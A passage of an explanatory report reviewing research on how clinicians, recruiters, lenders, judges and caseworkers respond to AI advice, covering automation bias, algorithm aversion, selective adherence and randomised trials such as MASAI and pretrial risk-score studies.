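An AI system's errors can mislead experts even when its performance hasn't declined. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

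| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. As Diagnostic Imaging noted, the researchers did not compare these results with readings made without AI. Some of the mistakes might therefore have occurred anyway.

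A later study tracked radiologists' eyes to see how wrong AI advice affects their reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. The radiologists also looked at the images less often and more briefly in those cases. This suggests that the lack of an AI warning made them search less, rather than that they saw the cancer and deferred to the AI. Telling radiologists to override the AI when they disagree would not help those who never noticed the cancer.

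Radiologists can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet AI assistance did not improve their performance on average. The research team attributed this to "automation neglect", in which doctors discount advice they should have used. The advice helped most when the doctor was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

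### Training and wrong advice

One proposed remedy is to teach clinicians about AI's weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

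The physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). That difference is an average over six cases, and in three of them the advice was sound. If scores on those three did not change, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Flawed advice lowered scores even though the physicians had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the loss.

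Training and access to a model can still be valuable when the advice is usually good. In a companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with similar training scored 71% if they could use a language model and 43% if they had only conventional resources. Comparing that 43% with the 73% above doesn't show that an AI that is wrong half the time is better than none, because the trials had different participants and may have used cases of different difficulty.

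More recently, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported that physicians facing similar planted errors scored 7.6 points higher when they saw accuracy cues alongside the advice.

### Average gains from diagnostic assistants

Other trials have left the AI's natural errors in place and measured whether its assistance helps overall. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, then found that clinicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*,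 gave 97 clinicians difficult kidney cases, with or without suggestions from GPT-5.

The table includes the companion trial from Pakistan. The trials used different cases and scoring methods, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
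| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 43% | 71% | 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In every row, clinicians with AI scored below the AI alone. In the kidney trial, this was mainly because clinicians did not take good advice. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they reached the correct diagnosis in only 85 of 178 cases.

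Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers in the AI group, including those GPT-5 agreed with. Clinicians had no wrong advice to resist in those cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how well they resist it.

### A trial in simulated consultations

Written cases contain all the relevant facts, whereas a doctor in a consultation has to ask for them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Madrid hold 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The researchers drew the cases from a set of 40 chosen for their difficulty. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the doctor could see an assistant that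 listened to the conversation, suggested diagnoses and proposed further questions. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, the correct one was among them in 75% of assisted consultations and 62% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 23). The doctors' first-listed diagnosis was correct 9 points more often with assistance, but this gain was not statistically significant. Assisted consultations took 11% longer. In an exploratory analysis, the assistant lowered accuracy by about 8 points in the easiest quarter of cases.

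During the unassisted consultations, the assistant also ran out of the doctors' sight. When its main suggestion was wrong and visible, doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, they did so in 19 of 47 (40%), presumably because the same symptoms misled both them and the AI. Without the hidden comparison, all 29 errors might have looked like over-reliance. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (confidence interval −3 to 37), so the trial is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a great deal of it.

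The unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up. This isolates the assistant's effect but probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be for a doctor who can consult a guideline or a search engine.

### How help and over-reliance fit together

AI advice can improve clinicians' average accuracy while also leading them to abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw the answer and sources from a language model called CORA and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

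| | Cases | Physician ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Physician right at first, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |

The physicians gained on balance because the first situation was over three times as common as the second. If they had behaved the same way but the second had been about 1.8 times as common as the first, gains and losses would have cancelled out. Experiments with many planted errors are therefore more likely to show losses, and trials of a strong model on difficult cases are more likely to show gains, even if clinicians respond to advice in the same way in both.

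Citations made physicians more willing to accept bad advice. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians whom CORA had already persuaded may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the question without AI, so some of the overall improvement may have come from taking a second look.

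The most realistic cases came from a specialist heart clinic at Stanford. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, gave nine general cardiologists the test results of 107 past patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist made an assessment with the help of AMIE, an experimental Google system, and another made one without it. Specialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13% of the assisted ones and 24% of the unassisted ones. Some of the paper's authors work at Google.

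The cardiologists also caught some of AMIE's mistakes. In one case, AMIE described two measurements of a patient's heart function as contradictory. The cardiologist caught the error because the chart showed that the patient had received treatment between the two tests, whereas AMIE had no access to the test dates.

### Relative skill and feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, suggests that the benefit of combining them depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than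 the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from a single set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate this. The AI was 73% accurate in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would be a problem for human oversight, because organisations often buy a system for tasks at which it outperforms their staff. Results also varied by type of task, with combinations of people and AI losing 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks, while their gain of 0.19 on creative tasks was not statistically significant.

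In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 doctors reviewed an AI's diagnoses well. They had up to 90 seconds with each patient's lung results before they saw the AI's diagnosis, and then chose from three options. Accuracy was 97.5% with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one. The cases may have been so easy that bad advice was unlikely to mislead the doctors.

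Explanations meant to help people judge AI advice made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The format of an explanation may not matter much either. Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decision trees, flowcharts, tables and highlighted text. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations.

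Participants may need to learn from experience when an explanation is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. When people received explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result.

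Feedback may also be less effective when it contradicts the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who would respond strongly to a treatment and those who would not. Both groups responded equally, but physicians who treated them and saw the results struggled to learn that the AI was wrong. On a real ward the evidence is usually worse, because outcomes arrive late and the treatment itself changes them.

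### From the laboratory to the ward

These experiments are good at establishing causes. When researchers decide at random who receives flawed advice, a difference in accuracy is probably due to the advice rather than to sicker patients or weaker doctors. It is much harder to predict from an experiment how large the effect would be in a hospital.

Error rates are one reason. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms and in half of the cases for one group in Pakistan. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read samples with and without an AI that was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 12 readings, a pathologist adopted the AI's wrong answer and did worse as a result. These made up 0.2% of all assisted readings, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong.

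The overall loss of accuracy in the mammogram experiment also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Inexperienced radiologists lost 60 percentage points of accuracy when it was wrong. That lowers their overall accuracy by 18 points when the AI errs in 30% of cases, but would lower it by only 1.2 points if the AI erred in 2%. This assumes that radiologists are equally likely to be misled by an error at both rates, but they could learn to check less carefully when errors are rare and so miss a larger share of them.

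Time pressure could also make review worse in practice than in the laboratory. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay a recording as often as they liked, and the doctors in Madrid had no patients waiting. But clinicians may take more care when a mistake would injure someone, and in practice they can examine the patient again or order another test.

Most of these experiments also had clinicians work alone, while hospital staff talk to each other. If ten doctors used the failing heart-sound system, and each independently had the experiment's 12.5% chance of noticing the failure, there would be a 74% chance that at least one noticed. Nurses' complaints about the number of sepsis alerts led the University of Michigan to pause them in 2020. But staff who share training and trust in a system may all miss the same fault, and a doctor who does notice still has to tell someone with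 the authority to switch the system off.

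## Experiments on recruiters, lenders and public officials

Experiments on hiring and lending tend to measure whether people's final choices favour one group, and whether biased or unbiased advice changes that. These decisions rarely have as clear a right answer as a medical diagnosis, where an experimenter can show doctors a deliberately wrong diagnosis and count how many accept it.

### Professionals who gave the advice little weight

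*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The team first needed applicants whose results it already knew, so in February 2023 it had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany spend five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money (about €4.30), which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

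The researchers trained AI models on these results to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how many sums the person they hired had solved, or how much the borrower had repaid. About a third decided without AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades for each applicant, and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

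Professionals chose the applicant the AI graded higher only about 55% of the time (chance would give 50%), even when the grades were two steps apart, the widest gap possible. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved by the applicants professionals hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicants the AI preferred | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |
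| Repayment by the borrowers professionals chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Repayment by the borrowers the AI preferred | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |

Professionals working alone did about as well as random selection, and the AI's advice didn't improve their results. They would have earned more by following it. The table probably overstates the AI's performance, because the models were trained on results from the same people they scored.

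The Commission has publicised this finding in two ways. The EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were "just as likely to follow" either system, which could easily be read as saying that they deferred to both. The two statements are compatible because the first describes how much the professionals relied on the advice, and the second describes whether it mattered which AI gave it. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, is clearer, concluding that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount a machine's advice, and not automation bias.

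### A weak influence that still changed the outcome

The grades did have some effect, even after the researchers adjusted for the applicants' characteristics. Professionals tended to favour women when they worked without AI, but this preference disappeared with the fair AI. The conference paper reports that the preference turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, while the fuller report finds this reversal among male professionals in particular.

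The results for nationality were different. German professionals favoured German applicants when they decided alone, and the fair AI did not change this. The generic AI made outcomes worse for Italian applicants, even among Italian professionals, who had shown no such preference on their own. Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't hide it from the person using the model, and the professionals could still see where each applicant came from.

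Before the experiment, the professionals had also stated what kind of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. This is mildly reassuring, because some economists had suggested that prejudiced people could use unbiased advice as a baseline to discriminate more precisely. But the advice did not reduce the influence of prejudice either.

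The professionals' descriptions of their own behaviour were unreliable. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to follow its grades. Those who used the generic AI thought it was as fair as other participants thought the fair AI was, even though the researchers had told them how the generic one worked. Employers may therefore learn very little by asking recruiters whether they rely too much on a tool.

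### Volunteers who copied the advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found far stronger reliance. They recruited 528 people living in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The participants were not professional recruiters, though many had some experience of hiring or managing staff.

Each participant saw four hiring scenarios with five male candidates and had four minutes to pick three for interview. Four of the five were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Their names and memberships of student and community groups made their race clear. The fifth candidate lacked the right experience and was there to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who didn't pick him had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

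The researchers decided in advance which candidates "the AI" would recommend, and used no working AI. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Moderately biased advice copied racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three existing language models, or reversed them. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often participants picked two White candidates and one other.

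| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they received no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices closely matched the AI's, with no statistically significant difference. Severely biased advice moved about 90% of choices for high-status jobs in the direction the AI favoured.

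If 90% of shortlists contain both White candidates and one of the other two, and the remaining 10% contain one White candidate and both of the others, a White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic candidate has a 55% chance. The ratio of these selection rates, called the impact ratio in New York bias audits, would be 0.58. Without advice, both chances are about 75%.

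Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by having some participants first take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Employers often use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by about 13%. This evidence is weak because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, although the overall pattern was, and participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

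Even participants who called the recommendations unimportant were sometimes swayed by them. They barely changed their choices when severe bias followed familiar stereotypes, such as favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs, but their choices shifted by 49% on average when equally severe bias went against the stereotype. People may find it easier to resist a bias they recognise, though the analysis was exploratory. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

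### Why the two results differ so much

People followed the strongest advice about 90% of the time in the American experiment and 55% in the European one, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random in both. The difference is probably due in part to the candidates. The American participants had little else to separate four equally good CVs, so they could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a worse candidate. The European applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had their own views about which of these mattered.

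The Europeans also earned more for a good choice and knew what kind of AI they had. The Americans received a flat fee of $8.65, and the researchers hid the purpose of the experiment from them until the end. Each American saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, and it is impossible to tell from a single shortlist whether two White names reflect bias or merit.

Professional experience may also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. But 13 studies are too few to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, and the radiologists who were misled by a supposed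 AI when reading mammograms were experts doing a familiar job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes only that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

### Risk scores and public officials

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again if released before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they could not judge well how accurate either they or the algorithm had been. The scores also pushed their predictions of risk up for Black defendants and down for White ones.

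People who respond unevenly to a risk score can create a disparity even if the score itself treats everyone alike. Suppose a judge would have put two defendants' risk at 30%, and the algorithm puts both at 40%. If the judge moves to 38% for the Black defendant but only to 32% for the White one, the same advice has produced a gap of six percentage points. The participants were not judges, however, and their answers did not affect anyone's freedom.

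Selective adherence is the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and disregard it otherwise. Researchers in the Netherlands tested for it by giving participants predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants showed no automation bias, but they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so special trust in machines was not the cause. The researchers found no selective adherence when they repeated the design with Dutch civil servants. That study took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made officials more careful than usual.

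Officials can also follow AI advice selectively for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found that police officers followed recommendations that confirmed their intuitive judgement. Recommendations that contradicted it did not change their minds, even with a good explanation. The advice only makes such officers more confident in decisions they have already made, so a sound system can't correct their mistakes, although a faulty one won't mislead them either.

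*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found another kind of selectivity in real casework. Caseworkers disregarded mid-range risk scores but paid attention to extreme ones. That may be sensible, since a middling score gives little reason to reconsider, but it means an agency should worry most about errors at the extremes. The study was observational, so it can't show what the caseworkers would have decided without the scores.

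### Copied bias and added bias

These findings conflict on how much people rely on AI, but they all show that human reviewers cannot be depended on to catch discrimination. The American volunteers mostly copied the system's bias, while the police officers kept to their own judgement, which could also be flawed. The European professionals sometimes followed the system and sometimes their own judgement.

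Suppose a recruiter's own choices favour one group by 10 percentage points, and biased advice can shift them by 5. The gap grows to 15 points if the AI favours the same group and shrinks to 5 if it favours the other, because the two biases partly cancel out. A fair AI leaves the gap at 10. The Joint Research Centre's results on nationality look much like this, but its results on gender don't quite fit. The fair AI should have left the preference for women in place, but the preference disappeared, and the experiment doesn't show why.

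Selective adherence is harder to detect. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 100 honest claimants from each of two groups. Officials clear 70 in one group but only 40 in the other, because the accusation seems more believable there. The agency then wrongly refuses 30 people in the first group and 60 in the second. A fairness test of the model would find equal numbers of errors, and the officials' combined override rate of 55% would suggest they were reviewing the flags carefully. To find the problem, the agency would have to compare the final decisions by group.

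### What hypothetical choices leave out

As with the experiments on clinicians, the size of these effects in real workplaces is much less certain than their cause. Nobody in the American experiment got or lost a job. The European applicants received money, but only about €6 on average, and their task, adding up numbers for five minutes, was not much like a real job.

The European experiment also removed one of the main reasons for having a human reviewer, which is that a person can find information the AI lacks. The researchers gave the AI only information that the professionals could also see, and the professionals could not phone a referee or ask about a gap in someone's career. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they were better than an AI at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities. They had no chance to show this in the experiment, so the results may understate what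 a good recruiter adds.

Neither experiment recorded what reviewers would have chosen for the same applicants before seeing the advice, so each can show an average shift but not whether a particular reviewer was persuaded or already agreed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares American military cadets with the general public, can distinguish these cases. Participants first identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then see a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and may change their answer.

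Workplace pressure is also missing. The professionals in the interviews said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A recruiter whose manager expects the tool's ranking to stand might follow it far more than 55% of the time, while one who has to defend each rejection to a colleague might follow it less. *Value alignment in the public sector*, a survey experiment with front-line officials scheduled for May and June 2026, varies the management style in its scenarios to test for such effects, but the scenarios are still hypothetical.

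Experiments also can't show how often the tools employers use are as biased as those in the laboratory. Wilson and colleagues based their moderate condition on real language models, but they invented the severe one to find out how far people would follow a biased tool.

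## Trials and decision records from working services

Some hospitals, courts and child protection agencies have randomised whether AI is used in real decisions. Others have kept records of when staff did not follow the AI's recommendations and what happened next.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, if it was 8 or higher, marks on the suspicious areas.

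The sensitivity, specificity and interval cancer rates below come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round, or within two years of the last round.

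| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. If every examination in the control group took two readings, those in the AI group took about 1.1 on average.

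The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, with a 20% increase in interval cancers as the limit. The upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit. This is good evidence that a screening programme can cut its reading by nearly half without a large rise in missed cancers, but much weaker evidence that AI support reduces missed cancers.

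The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Sensitivity would have risen to 78% even if interval cancers had not fallen. These averages suggest that most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have had a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

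MASAI mainly tested a way of allocating radiologists' attention, not their ability to correct the AI. When the AI gave a low score to a woman with cancer, one radiologist read her mammogram instead of two. The programme still found more cancers overall, but the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so it can't show which change was responsible.

### Risk scores in child protection

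American child protection agencies receive many more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly chosen households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years.

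The tool used the family's records but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard in full. Workers could ignore the score, and they wrote it down in at least 73% of the discussions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with hospital records, which the agency did not control. They combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment into one index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the tool (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from an average of 0.17 per child, and the other five components also fell, but none of the six changes was individually significant at the 5% level.

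These results are encouraging but fragile. Earlier versions of the paper also reported a highly statistically significant narrowing of gaps in harm between groups of children. Grimon and Mills later traced this to an error in how a statistical command handled their data, and the corrected reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Teams with the tool did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, using information other than the score. With the tool, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Their discussion notes more often included who else lived in the family and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to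 the new allegation. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes.

A high score doesn't show that an investigation would help. In Colorado, the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score predicting what happens without intervention gives the same high risk to people who will come to harm only if nobody intervenes and to people who will come to harm either way.

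In a second trial, supervisors did respond to high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Access increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that racial disparities widened. However, later reports measure harm less directly than hospital visits do, and a child in foster care has less contact with the home that prompted the original report.

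The effect of a score may also wear off. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, teams with access to scores investigated fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. Both effects were small and faded after the early months. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial, so she had little reason to understate the effect of scores.

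### Judges who receive a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new offence, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment. The judge could accept, modify or ignore it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the experiment the first randomised field trial of its kind.

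*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in 24% when the judge had. The advice therefore had some influence, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly.

An error here means releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court, or requiring bail from someone who would have done neither. The second kind never shows up in the records, which is the selective labels problem again, but randomisation gets around it. Let r be the share of all cases in which the judge releases someone who then offends, s the share in which the judge releases someone who does not, and q the unknown share of people who would not offend if released. The total error rate is

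r + (q − s).

The court assigned cases essentially at random, so q is the same on average with and without the recommendation, and it cancels out when we subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose the judge releases 750 people in each group of 1,000 cases, and 150 of them offend without the recommendation and 130 with it. With the recommendation, the judge wrongly releases 20 fewer people and rightly releases 20 more. The judge therefore also requires bail from 20 fewer people who did not need it, and makes 40 fewer errors in total.

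Following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

A larger trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from the paperwork alone, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues report that the assessment recommended release but the judge required cash bail in 52.7% of all cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation and 46.1% of all cases where the judge had. Among the people recommended for release, judges required cash bail for about 80% when they did not see the recommendation and 72% when they did.

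The Utah judges were usually harsher than the advice, while the Wisconsin judge was usually more lenient. Both places used the same scores but converted them into recommendations with different formulas. Frequent disagreement can therefore be about how many people to release as well as who is dangerous.

### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separated these two kinds of disagreement in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so the judge's strictness or leniency did not affect the comparison. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the algorithm would have chosen better.

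The judge would have detained some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so Angelova and colleagues estimated the detained people's outcomes from the results of other judges, who received cases almost at random.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked cases at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

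The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their better results seem to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, detaining more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

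These findings assume that judges should only try to prevent missed court dates and new offences. The law in that city sets only those goals, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only one type of misconduct. Elsewhere, an override that looks like a mistake might serve another legitimate purpose.

The judge in the Wisconsin trial did better than the formula's recommendations, which seems to conflict with the earlier evidence. However, that comparison reflected how strict the formula was as well as how well it ranked people. A formula that recommends bail too often will make many errors even if its ranking is good, and holding the release rate constant removes that disadvantage. The Wisconsin judge may also have been unusually good.

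Recommendations can also change decisions for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This may be because judges who follow the recommendation take less of the blame if a released defendant commits a crime.

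### Screeners who resisted faulty scores

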